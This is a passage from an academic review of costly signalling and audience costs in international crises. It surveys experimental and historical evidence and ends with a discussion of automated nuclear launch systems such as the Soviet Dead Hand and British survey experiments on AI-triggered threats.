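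The size of the penalty is much less certain. The benchmark, an earlier American experiment with 451 people, found a fall of 1.36 points, more than twice the 0.64 in the new American sample. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, which can make first estimates too high, but the American public may also have changed.

Bassan-Nygate and colleagues tested only the direction of each effect, because the theories behind their experiments don't predict its size. Direction is enough to show whether people punish empty threats, but whether the punishment can tie a leader's hands depends on its size.

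### What people are punishing

The two versions of Tomz's story differ in more than one way. A president who backs down has broken his word, but he has also threatened war, which some people dislike whatever happens next. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the penalty for breaking one's word an *inconsistency cost* and the penalty for making the threat a *belligerence cost*. They designed an experiment to separate the two and concluded that the usual comparison may overstate how much people care about inconsistency.

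To separate the penalty for belligerence from the penalty for inconsistency, a researcher needs to know how people judge the threat before they learn of any retreat. In an invented example, 60 per cent of people approve of a president who stays out, 52 per cent approve of one who has just made a threat, and 40 per cent approve once the president has backed down. Comparing only the first and last groups gives an audience cost of 20 points, but 8 of those points are for belligerence and only 12 are for inconsistency.

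In the terms of Fearon's 1997 article, the belligerence cost is a sunk cost, and only the inconsistency cost ties the leader's hands.

The deterrence game shows why this matters. Take a total penalty of 0.6, and divide it in the same proportions, so that a defender loses 0.24 by making a threat and another 0.36 by backing down. A low type that bluffed would expect

0.32 − 0.24 − 0.6 × 0.36 = −0.136.

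If the whole 0.6 were for backing down, the bluffer's expected payoff would be −0.04. The belligerence cost therefore makes bluffing less attractive, because the bluffer suffers it even when the challenger stays away. But it also lowers the high type's expected payoff from 1.38 to 1.14.

The split also makes lock-in harder. A penalty of 1.1 for backing down is enough to make a low type fight. But if 0.44 of that is for making the threat, retreating adds only 0.66 to the penalty, and the low type will yield. An experiment that measures only the total can therefore make a leader look committed to a war the leader would avoid.

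How much of the penalty is for inconsistency and how much is for belligerence depends on who supports the leader. Hawks worry that inconsistency will damage the country's reputation, while doves worry just as much about the damage from belligerence. A threat should therefore be closer to a pure tied-hands signal when the leader depends on hawks.

If people dislike inconsistency itself, they should also object when a president promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy, McKoy and their colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In* (2015). The president lost support both for backing out of a threat and for "backing in" to a conflict, but lost more for backing out. This is good evidence that people care about consistency. Since the president was inconsistent in both cases, the larger penalty for backing out suggests that something besides inconsistency explains part of it.

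People may be punishing leaders for seeming incompetent. In Tomz's "back down" version, the president tries to stop an invasion and fails, while in the "stay out" version he never tries. Nomikos and Sambanis argue in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) that earlier survey scenarios mixed up different reasons for disapproval. In a research summary for Duck of Minerva, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), Nomikos writes that people care more about whether a leader seems competent than about how the leader manages the country's reputation, and that existing studies overestimate audience costs.

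A leader who expects to look incompetent after a failed bluff still has a reason not to bluff, but voters' motive for punishing a retreat affects how the leader can escape the penalty. A leader can hope to present the retreat as a clever decision if voters care about competence, whereas a retreat will hurt the leader however well it turns out if they care about the country's word.

People do not punish every broken threat. *Trade Rage* describes an experiment in which an American president threatens another country with tariffs. Americans disapproved of the threat but generally supported the president for backing down. Such a threat carries a belligerence cost but no inconsistency cost. It cannot tie the president's hands, because backing down would be popular.

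### Excuses for a retreat

In survey experiments, the hypothetical president often abandons a threat without explaining why. Real leaders usually give a reason, and they can choose the one that works best.

Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, found that a president can reduce the penalty by saying that new information justified the retreat. Levy and his colleagues found that respondents even rewarded a president who cited new information when backing out of a threat. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that the audience cost also shrank when the president justified backing down as being "in America's interest." The opponent can also provide the justification, as Quek found in his experiments on counterthreats, reassurance and normative framing. Leaders can also reduce the penalty by proposing a compromise themselves,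 although the audience's reaction depends on its ideology.

Penalties measured without an excuse are therefore closer to a maximum than to what a leader should expect.

Some excuses for backing down do not encourage bluffing. Suppose voters forgave a retreat only when circumstances had really changed, for example because the enemy turned out to have twice as many troops. A leader who never meant to fight could not count on such a change, so the risk of punishment would still discourage bluffing, while a leader who had meant to fight could avoid a disastrous war. But "new information" in a crisis often comes from secret intelligence, which voters cannot check. If they accept the claim whenever a president makes it, bluffers can make it too.

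### Parties and governments

Evers and colleagues tested whether voters forgive a president from their own party for backing down. They ran their experiment during the presidential transition of 2016, when American politics was already sharply divided. Respondents read about a leader who made a threat and backed down, identified as Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "The President." Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally, and both accepted the national interest as an excuse, even though Democrats doubted Trump's credibility.

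This makes the penalty more useful as a commitment, because a leader cannot rely on loyal supporters to ignore a retreat. But Trump had not yet taken office, so respondents had no record of presidential threats to defend or attack. After several years of real disputes, partisans may know which side they are supposed to take.

Schwartz and Blair (2020) found that people punish women leaders more severely than men for backing down after a threat, and attributed this to gender stereotypes. According to audience-cost theory, a woman's threat should then be more credible, but only if her opponent knows about the harsher punishment.

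People in autocracies also disapprove of empty threats. In *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020), Li and Chen surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults and found that empty threats and commitments expose the Chinese government to public disapproval. Takei and colleagues cite similar results from other experiments in China and one in Russia.

Disapproval may be less of a threat to a government that does not face competitive elections. As Weeks argued, an audience must be able to act together as well as want to punish the leader. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has described how the Chinese government can make public anger more dangerous to itself by allowing nationalist protests during a dispute. It then risks the protesters turning on it if it retreats, whereas suppressing the protests keeps it free to compromise. A survey can measure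 how angry people would be about a retreat, but not how likely they are to protest.

### The historians' objection

Researchers have mostly failed to find audience costs in the records of real crises. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found no evidence of them in any crisis since 1945. Leaders rarely made clear threats that they could later break. The public cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether the leader's words matched it, and cared about the nation's honour whether or not the leader had made a threat. Trachtenberg (2012) examined a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence of audience costs either.

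Snyder and Borghard add that where leaders did seem to fear the public, the public was often hawkish. Such a leader may fear looking like a bluffer, or may fear refusing a fight that voters want. The clearest evidence for the theory would be a public that opposed a war but still punished its leader for not carrying out a threat to start it.

Fearon used President Kennedy's televised speech about the blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis as an example of a public threat. If the theory explains the outcome, Khrushchev should have realised that backing down had become too politically damaging for Kennedy. But Trachtenberg found that Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously into account, and Snyder and Borghard argue that he behaved as if he did not understand Kennedy's audience costs.

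Defenders of the theory reply that the penalty is missing from the historical record because of selection. Gartzke and Lupu similarly argue that audience costs are hard to detect because they are a mechanism rather than an effect. *Thirty Years of the Audience Cost Theory* (Hoshiro 2025), a review of the debate, also focuses on correlations and mechanisms. A correlation between public threats and successful outcomes could have many causes, such as a wish to protect the country's reputation abroad, so it does not by itself show that audience costs produced those outcomes.

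Selection is a good explanation for why historians find few leaders who suffered for backing down, but it accounts less well for evidence about what leaders were thinking. A leader who stood firm for fear of the voters had reason to tell close advisers, and historians can read records of many such conversations. If leaders seldom mentioned this fear even in crises where they kept their threats, selection does not explain why. Their silence is not conclusive, since politicians may not want to admit that they are risking a war to protect their popularity.

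The shortage of clear threats can support either side. Leaders may make vague threats because they fear the penalty for backing down from clear ones, which would mean that audience costs are real. But a leader who leaves himself room to back down has not tied his hands, so audience costs could be large in principle and still do little to make actual threats believable.

Schlesinger and Levy (2021), who studied Britain in the Schleswig-Holstein crisis of 1863–4, argue that leaders may be unaware of audience costs, and that using them may be a learned practice rather than a constant feature of international politics. If so, older crises are weak evidence about what leaders do now. The formal theory would also be less general than it appears, because a model in which every player understands the penalty would apply only where players had learned to understand it.

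The experiments and the historical studies are therefore compatible. Most people disapprove of an empty threat when a researcher describes one in a few clear sentences. This does not show that leaders make threats that clear, that voters notice when leaders break them, or that the opposing government expects voters to disapprove.

### Whether the other side expects the punishment

The registered report by Takei and colleagues deals with the last of these doubts. It tests whether people in the country that receives a threat believe the sender's public would punish its leader for backing down, rather than whether people punish their own leader.

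In October 2025 the researchers recruited 1,404 Americans through Prolific, a website for survey participants. The respondents read that a fictional Country A objected to an American military base in a neighbouring country. In one version, the leader of Country A threatened to remove the base by force if the United States did not withdraw. In the other, the leader made no threat. In both versions, the United States kept the base and Country A did nothing. The respondents then judged whether the people of Country A would approve of their leader's handling of the situation.

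| Government of Country A | Fall in expected approval after an empty threat |
|---|---|
| Democracy | 27.1 percentage points |
| Dictatorship | 30.0 percentage points |
| Both together | 28.6 percentage points |

The Americans clearly expected an empty threat to be unpopular in the country that made it. They did not expect a democratic public to be harsher than one living under a dictator, and the small difference in the table could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.579).

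Takei and colleagues conclude that democratic and autocratic leaders can both tie their hands by raising domestic audience costs. The result supports one necessary part of that claim. Respondents said how popular the leader would be, not whether an unpopular dictator would lose anything by it. They were also members of the public who had just read a short summary of the dispute, whereas Khrushchev was a head of government with many other things to think about. The researchers defend their sample partly by noting that earlier work on resolve found similar results among the American public and members of the Israeli parliament.

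### From disapproval to a binding cost

Even a large fall in approval may be too small to change what a leader does. Tomz's comparison shows whether a president who backs down is less popular than one who stayed out. But a president who has already made a threat must choose between backing down and fighting.

Suppose 50 per cent of voters would approve of staying out and 40 per cent of backing down, so that the audience cost is 10 points. If 45 per cent would approve of fighting and losing, a president who cared only about popularity would fight. If only 30 per cent would approve of fighting and losing, the same president would back down. The audience cost is the same in both cases, but it creates lock-in only in the first.

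Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, therefore compared backing down with all of the president's other options. They found that audience costs can be so large, relative to the approval lost by going to war, that in some circumstances a president would be certain to prefer fighting an unwinnable war to backing down. This is the best experimental evidence that the penalty for backing down can commit a leader to fight. But the study compares the options only by their effect on approval, so a president who also cares about the deaths and expense of a losing war would need to face a larger penalty before choosing to fight.

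Surveys can measure approval of a leader's handling of the crisis or of the leader in general. Takei and colleagues ask about each separately, following Croco, Hanmer and McDonald (2021), who re-examined audience costs in more realistic settings. Voters may strongly disapprove of a retreat and still support a president whose economic policy they like, so general approval is the better guide to whether the leader will stay in office.

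The penalty measured in a survey can shrink considerably before it affects a leader's decision, as some invented figures show. Suppose an empty threat lowers approval of how the president handled the crisis by 20 points, but lowers general approval by only 5. Half of that 5-point drop fades before the next election, and each remaining point reduces the president's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. Backing down then raises the president's chance of losing office by 5 percentage points.

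Whether that is enough depends on how much the president values office compared with the disputed good. In the deterrence game, the good is worth 0.8 to a low type, and the penalty has to be 0.533 to stop every bluff. A 5 per cent risk of losing office amounts to that penalty only if office is worth about 10.7, more than thirteen times as much as the good. A president might well value office that much more than a small foreign base, but perhaps not that much more than a large province. If office were worth only five times as much as the good, the penalty would be 0.2, and two out of five low types would bluff. If it were worth two and a half times as much, the penalty would be 0.1, and all of them would bluff.

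## How receivers read costly signals

A costly signal informs a challenger only if the challenger works out what it implies. In the deterrence game, the challenger must realise that a low type would not have paid 0.32. Formal models assume that every challenger reasons this way, but real people may not.

### Paying for a signal that receivers discount

For his 2016 article, Quek ran three controlled experiments on sunk costs. People acted as senders and receivers in a deterrence dispute, and Quek randomly assigned high resolve to some senders. Outside the laboratory, a costly signal almost always arrives with other information. A government that sees troops mobilise has also heard speeches and read intelligence reports, and it is hard to tell which of these changed its mind.

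Senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as Fearon's model predicts. Senders expected receivers to give way in response, but they did not. Quek concludes that the logic of sinking costs is strong for senders but not for receivers. Takei and colleagues describe the result more starkly, saying that sunk costs did not change how credible receivers found the threats.

A gap between what senders expect and what receivers do does not by itself show who is mistaken. Suppose that 80 per cent of high types and 40 per cent of low types pay. If the types are equally common, a challenger that sees a payment should put the probability of a high type at 2/3. In the deterrence game, it would then attack 82 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent if it had learned nothing. A sender that expected the payment to convince the challenger it was a high type, and so to reduce attacks to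 60 per cent, would face more attacks than it expected even if the challenger reasoned perfectly. Quek nevertheless attributes the failure to the receivers.

If many receivers ignore a sunk cost, the sender can lose by paying it. Suppose half of all challengers draw the right inference and the other half keep their prior. A high type that pays 0.32 then faces an attack with probability 0.74, and the probability of war is 0.37, about halfway between its values with and without a working signal. Paying is still worthwhile because it saves the high type 0.54 by preventing attacks. But if fewer than about 30 per cent of challengers understood the signal, a high type would do better not to pay.

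This risk falls on a low type that locks itself in, since a high type that ties its hands never incurs the penalty. When the challenger's value is at most 1.5, a low type's expected payoff from lock-in is 0.19 if every challenger understands the commitment. If half of them ignore it, its expected payoff falls to −0.24 and the probability of war rises from 0.33 to 0.57.

Senders outside the laboratory may not follow the logic of sinking costs as closely as Quek's participants did. In later work, Quek observes that policymakers rarely cite this logic when they send costly signals.

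### What Israeli legislators concluded

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, reported a more favourable result. Their survey experiment compared decision makers from the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, with the public. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved the sender seemed to each group.

However, the leaders differed in how credible they found the signals, depending on their general disposition in foreign policy and not on how much military or political experience they had.

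Some variation of this kind is compatible with Bayes' rule. In the earlier mobilisation example, an observer who initially thought high and low resolve equally likely ended up assigning high resolve a probability of 4/5. An observer who initially thought only a fifth of defenders had high resolve should end up at 1/2. The mobilisation multiplies the odds of high resolve by four for both observers, but they still disagree about the defender because they started with different beliefs.

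This could not happen if the signal separated the types perfectly, because both observers would then be certain. So the legislators' disagreement suggests that they did not regard the signals as proof. They may also have disagreed about how often an unresolved state would send them. In either case, a sender that does not know who will read its signal cannot be sure how much it needs to spend.

The finding about experience is less certain. Takei and colleagues warn that experiments on elites often have too few participants to detect small effects, so experience might have an effect too small for this study to detect. They also cite earlier work by Yarhi-Milo, which found that experienced leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on their adversaries' signals.

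A signal's purpose can also affect whether receivers believe it. *Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans took aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubted conciliatory ones. They found hostility credible when another country mobilised a small proportion of its army, but did not believe it was being conciliatory even when it removed a large proportion. Respondents were judging whether a country was hostile, not how far it would go over a particular dispute. Still, the result suggests that a sender will find it harder to prove restraint than aggression.

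### How both results can hold

The Israeli study measured people's beliefs about the sender's resolve, while Quek looked at whether receivers gave way. A signal can change those beliefs a great deal but have only a small effect on what receivers do. In the deterrence game, if the challenger's belief that it faces a high type rises from 1/2 to 4/5, the probability of an attack falls only from 0.89 to 0.75. Most challengers that still attack value the good at more than 1 and would attack even a defender that was certain to fight.

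The studies also judged signals by different standards. Yarhi-Milo and her co-authors could call a signal effective if it changed people's assessments at all, while Quek compared receivers' behaviour with what senders had expected. If senders expected a signal to prevent 40 attacks in 100 and it prevented 10, the first study would report an effect and the second would report that the signal did less than senders expected.

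The size of the cost may be another reason. In the survey experiment he published later, Quek found that a high sunk cost made a threat more believable, but he did not find the same effect for a low one.

A survey reader also has a simpler task than a player in a game. The reader judges a dispute from the outside, while the player has to work out why the other person paid. Takei and colleagues, citing Quek, mention two possible obstacles: the logic of costly signals is complicated, and people may be bad at putting themselves in an opponent's position. These obstacles should matter less when the signal is a threat to use force, because the threat is explicit, while the receiver has to infer what a payment means.

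Takei and colleagues found that American respondents took such threats seriously. The respondents judged how likely Country A was to attack if the United States kept its base, before learning that Country A would do nothing. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 percentage points when Country A was a democracy and by 23.7 points when it was a dictatorship. The difference between these two effects could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.716). The researchers contrast this with Quek's result and infer that receivers interpret tied-hands signals correctly.

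That inference goes a little too far. The respondents compared a public threat with silence, so they may have responded to the threat's content rather than to the penalty for backing down. A threat shows that Country A cares about the base, and respondents had less reason to think so when the leader was silent. Takei and colleagues make a similar point about earlier research, including the Israeli study. That research tested public threats on the assumption that they create large audience costs, but a public threat could also be credible because the sender wants to protect its reputation abroad. To isolate the audience cost, an experiment would have to keep the threat the same and vary only the punishment for abandoning it.

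### When states choose their signals

Governments choose when to send signals, whereas researchers can assign them at random. In the deterrence game, a sunk cost is informative because the defender chooses to pay it. If a lottery forced some defenders to pay 0.32, challengers who knew this would learn nothing from the payment. Researchers who study real signals therefore cannot simply remove the effect of selection. The difficulty comes from unobserved reasons for signalling that also affect the outcome.

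Suppose that in dangerous disputes, where the challenger's value may be as high as 2.5, high-type defenders can sink costs, and challengers attack 60 per cent of those that do. In quieter disputes, where the challenger's value is never above 0.71, nobody can signal, and challengers also attack 60 per cent of defenders. Without the signal, challengers would have attacked 89 per cent of the defenders in the dangerous disputes, but a historian who compared the two groups would conclude that the signal made no difference.

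### The Berlin Crisis

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, examined how the White House read Soviet signals during the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. The crisis began when Khrushchev publicly gave the Western allies six months to leave West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. Standard theory predicts that public statements should be at least as credible as actions, because they tie the speaker's hands, and that private statements should be the least credible. Katagiri and Min expected private statements to be more effective than public ones, and actions to be more effective than either.

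They drew on four bodies of evidence:

- **Actions:** 91 hostile events reported in the *New York Times*.
- **Private statements:** 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables from American missions in Moscow, Bonn and Berlin.
- **Public statements:** 10,715 broadcasts and press releases that an American intelligence service had recorded and translated.
- **White House assessments:** 3,726 internal documents from the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations.

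They divided the documents into passages of 300 words and marked about 1,900 of these by hand, according to whether each one expressed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin or, in the White House papers, concern about it. A statistical model learned from these examples and classified the rest. Katagiri and Min then tested whether Soviet signals in a given week went together with more concern in the White House. The average week had about 2.5 White House documents of this kind. In their draft of April 2018, one additional signal changed that number as follows:

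| Soviet signal | Immediate change | Long-run change |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | +4.5 to +6.3% | +11.6 to +16.5% |
| Private threat by a senior official | +2.1 to +3.3% | +5.4 to +8.4% |
| Any private threat | +0.6 to +1.0% | +1.6 to +2.6% |
| Public threat by a senior official | +0.7 to +1.1% | +1.8 to +2.8% |
| Any public threat | −0.4 to −0.2% | −1.1 to −0.6% |

The estimates for public threats are all close enough to zero to be due to chance, so Katagiri and Min rank actions first, private statements second and public statements last.

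They attribute this to noise in the public statements. The Soviet Union made thousands of public statements about Berlin, aimed at its own people, its allies and the West at once, and these varied more in how threatening they were than private statements did. A private message had one audience, and the sender could make it more precise. Officials in Washington also had little time to sort through the public statements. The National Security Council explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin in only 13 of 172 meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death.

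Katagiri and Min give an example of a public signal that its audience misread. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show its resolve to the Soviet Union. The alert puzzled Soviet leaders. Many decided that Nixon wanted to distract the American public from the Watergate scandal, while others underestimated how serious the alert was. Each side had misread the other's public signals, and they ended the standoff through private messages.

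The top of the ranking is weaker evidence for sunk costs than it appears. In 81 of the 91 actions, soldiers stopped or detained military convoys and transports. Stopping a convoy takes few resources, but the dispute was over access to Berlin, so the White House had to respond whatever it inferred about Soviet resolve, and its alarm may have been about the incident itself.

The order further down is uncertain. The estimate for senior officials' public threats is so imprecise that these could have as large an effect as private ones. The private statements were also filtered, because embassies chose which conversations were worth reporting, while the translation service tried to record everything. Restricting both sets to senior officials reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it.

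Katagiri and Min assume that if Soviet threats and White House concern rise together, the threats helped cause the concern. But both could be responses to something else, such as an American move that alarmed Washington and provoked Moscow. The results largely hold when Katagiri and Min use the previous week's signals, which makes it less likely that White House concern was driving Soviet threats, but a slow build-up of tension could still have caused both. The results also depend on which threats the Soviet Union chose to make in public. Khrushchev withdrew his first ultimatum within months, and after that the White House had good reason to discount his public words. If it did, the study shows how officials read a sender that had already backed down, which is different from how they would read a first public threat.

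Averages can also hide the effect of an exceptional statement. Most of the public threats were vague, hostile remarks, which leave plenty of room for retreat. Explicit ultimatums with deadlines are much closer to tied-hands signals, but there were too few to study separately. The five months around the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961, when public commitments should have mattered most, provide only 22 or 23 weekly observations. Katagiri and Min could show that public statements were still noisier than private ones in those months, but they could not show how much either influenced the White House.

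### Treaties and weapons on foreign soil

Fuhrmann and Sechser compare alliances with nuclear deployments, both signals that states send before any crisis begins. In a summary published by the LSE (2014), they conclude that public alliance commitments are more effective than nuclear forces stationed abroad, although a treaty is only a "scrap of paper". They call the case for keeping American nuclear weapons in Europe particularly weak, since commitments backed by weapons based elsewhere should deter just as well.

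This may be consistent with the Berlin study, even though public words did worst there, because a treaty stands out from the daily flow of speeches. It names the ally and the obligation, and it stays in force for years. If noise explains why the White House discounted Soviet broadcasts, we should expect challengers to notice treaties.

The results in *Signaling Alliance Commitments* could arise even if challengers understand sunk costs. Once a treaty has convinced a challenger that the defender will fight, the challenger learns nothing more from the weapons. In the deterrence game, a defender that has already revealed itself as a high type faces an attack with probability 0.6, and incurring a further sunk cost of 0.32 would not reduce this. A fair test would need weapons stationed in countries that had no treaty, or had one that challengers doubted.

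Selection hides more of the weapons' benefit if governments send them to the allies most likely to be attacked. Sorg's dissertation on American nuclear deployments found little support for explanations based on deterring attacks on allies. The evidence largely fitted a wish to reassure allies and maintain a sphere of influence, and it also supported a wish to project power. These findings reduce the concern about selection, though an ally that asks for reassurance may well have a dangerous neighbour.

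A nuclear state also chooses which countries to offer a treaty, and it may choose only those that it would defend anyway and that challengers already expect it to defend. Countries with treaties are safer in the comparison, but some of that safety may come from the shared interests that led to the treaty.

### Troops, ships and aircraft

Abigail Post has studied the signals states send to back up demands during a crisis. Most of her cases involve *compellence*, in which a state threatens another to make it do something, such as withdraw, rather than to stop it from acting (deterrence). Her conclusions have changed over time.

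In her master's thesis, *Strength in Signals*, Post (2014) compared shows of force on land, at sea and in the air. She found that the target was no more likely to comply when the sender had sunk larger costs, but was more likely to comply when the signal tied the sender's hands at all. All three kinds of force worked equally well.

Post (2019), in *Flying to Fail*, used new data on 210 cases of compellence and, unlike earlier work, found that threats backed by air power were less likely to succeed than those backed by land or naval forces. Post argues that air mobilisation shows a lack of resolve because it costs less money, leads to fewer deaths, does the leader less political harm, does little to raise the risk of a clash and hardly changes the balance of power.

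If she is right, targets read costly signals much as the theory predicts. When a government chooses the least costly way to look tough, they infer that it does not care enough to do more. Selection supports this reading, because the choice of aircraft is itself evidence of how little the government cares. But governments may also send aircraft when the target is far away or the demand is hard to meet. Threats would fail more often in such cases even if the target inferred nothing from the aircraft.

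Post's four reasons are also hard to separate, since land forces tend to cost more, commit the leader more and fight better all at once. In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser tried to separate the political effects of mobilisation from the military ones. They found that mobilising during a crisis makes threats more effective, but probably because it changes the local balance of power, not because it ties the leader's hands.

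This matches Slantchev's argument that troops can deter by making war worse for the opponent. The success of mobilisation is therefore poor evidence that receivers understand costly signals.

Selection probably makes mobilisation look less useful than it is, because a government may mobilise only after lesser threats have failed, when its opponent is unlikely to give way at all. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* (Glick-Unterman, 2020) suggests that by this stage leaders may be using costly signals mainly for other purposes, such as preparing for war, justifying an intervention or showing that they have reached their last resort. Post and Sechser found that mobilisation had a positive effect despite this selection. But if leaders mobilise when they already expect to fight, the target may be responding to preparations for an attack rather than to a signal meant to avoid one.

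## Automated threats and automated signalling rules

A leader who has made a public threat can still accept the penalty and back down. Challengers know this, so they have some reason to go ahead anyway. A machine could make the leader more believable by carrying out the threat itself, so that nobody can reconsider, or by choosing which signal to send while leaving the decision to fight with the leader.

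### Letting a computer carry out the threat

Nuclear threats are especially hard to believe, because carrying one out against another nuclear power risks devastating retaliation. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation could make these threats more credible. The prospect of retaliation doesn't affect a launch program unless a programmer includes it, so a computer could carry out a threat that a leader would abandon. Other ways of raising the risk of nuclear war, such as putting missiles on high alert or giving junior officers the authority to fire, still leave the final decision to a person.

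In the deterrence game, an automatic response deters by locking the defender in, not by revealing how much the defender values the good.

Taking people out of the decision also removes a protection against mistakes. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it was a false alarm and did not pass the warning to his superiors. An officer in Petrov's position makes an accidental launch less likely, but also gives an adversary some hope that a deliberate one will not happen.

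### Dead Hand

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. It came online in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once officers activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the Soviet leadership, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

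The Dead Hand threat was only partly automatic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the system left the launch to one man with a button, who could have refused to press it.

It was also a secret, though IEEE Spectrum calls it an open secret from 1993, eight years after it came online. The headline of UPI's *U.S. unaware of Soviet 'doomsday machine'* (2009) suggests that American officials had not known about it. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, when the journalist Nicholas Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." But experts on the Russian military had been publishing articles about it since the early 1990s.

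Dead Hand could not deter an adversary that had not heard of it, but it could still serve its purpose, which was to make sure that the Soviet Union could retaliate if an American attack killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call it a fundamentally defensive system. They worry more that a state might protect a conquest with an automated threat of nuclear attack on anyone who intervened.

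### The hidden off switch

An automated threat works only if the adversary believes that the system exists, that someone has switched it on and that nobody will override it. This is the weakest part of the argument. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that people would still have to design and activate the system, and perhaps refrain from overriding it. Leaders may be unwilling to give up that much control. Horowitz notes that China, France, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such pledge.

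The deterrence game shows why a challenger should be suspicious of a claim that a response is automated and irreversible. When the challenger's value can be as high as 2.5, a low type that really automated its response would have an expected payoff of −0.292, so it would rather stay silent. If it could convince the challenger that the system was irreversible while secretly keeping an off switch, it would deter 40 per cent of challengers and yield to the rest, for an expected payoff of 0.32. When the challenger's value is at most 1.5, the low type's expected payoff is 0.193 with a real system and 0.533 with a fake one.

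In both versions, a low type prefers a fake system, which deters just as many challengers and never forces the low type into a war. If the challenger cannot inspect the system, announcing it is cheap talk.

An automated launch system would be very difficult to inspect. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state is unlikely to share the system's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. They also recognise that a state has an incentive to bluff. An adversary might learn the truth from spies or intercepted messages, and a state that had told the truth about automation before would be easier to believe. A demonstration could also help, but it would show only that the system can work, not that it is switched on during a particular crisis.

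Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that leaders could stake their reputations on the system by announcing it publicly. This would make the claim more credible, but the adversary would then be relying on the leader's fear of being caught in a lie. Automation was supposed to make the threat believable without relying on a person's fear of a penalty.

They argue that the adversary only needs to see a reasonable chance that the system is real. Whether a small chance is enough depends on how bad the war would be. Suppose challengers know that the defender is of the low type and see a one in ten chance that its automatic response is real. In the deterrence game, where war costs the challenger 0.4, this would deter fewer than 2 per cent of challengers. If war cost the challenger 40, it would deter all of them. An unverified claim of automation could therefore be worth making about nuclear weapons,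 even if it would achieve little in a smaller dispute.

### A nuclear threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to see how people would react to an automated threat. Participants read a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people still decide whether to launch. In the other, Putin announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

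Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed this line, and how likely it was to launch them by mistake even if NATO did not. They also said whether they would support crossing the line.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Nuclear threats each person read about | One | One | Both |
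| Did automation make the threat more credible? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No |
| Did it increase fear of an accident? | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No |
| Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, by about 9 points |

In the first study, the share of people who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9 per cent with the ordinary threat to 20 per cent with the automated one. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it. Automation did not clearly increase support for military spending or for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, contrary to what Schwartz and Horowitz expected. They suggest that either kind of nuclear threat had pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

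The increased fear of accidents complicates the result, because backing down makes sense only if it reduces the risk of an attack. In an invented example, the chance of a nuclear strike under human control is 40 per cent if NATO intervenes and 20 per cent if it stays out. If automation raises these chances to 52 and 33 per cent, staying out reduces the risk by 19 points instead of 20, so NATO has slightly less reason to back down.

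Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might nevertheless encourage the target to give way. This would be reasonable if giving way ended the crisis and led Russia to switch the system off. The participants may also have found the automated threat more frightening without working out how much safer complying would make them.

### Why the members of parliament answered differently

Participants in the first study read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later studies because a real system might well include an override. The milder wording may explain why the second study found no clear effect on support for crossing the line. It cannot fully explain why the MPs found the automated threat no more credible, because the second public sample read the same wording and found the threat more credible.

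The small number of MPs does not fully explain the result either. Each MP also read a version in which Putin gave only a vague warning. Schwartz and Horowitz report in *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the study, that the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat and 39.1 per cent after an automated one. The study could detect the 4.2-point increase from the vague warning to the explicit threat, so it would probably have detected an effect of automation anywhere near 12 points.

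Reading several versions in a row may have encouraged the MPs to give consistent answers, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this is rarely a serious problem. They think the MPs may have understood nuclear deterrence better, but admit that the average MP is far from an expert on it.

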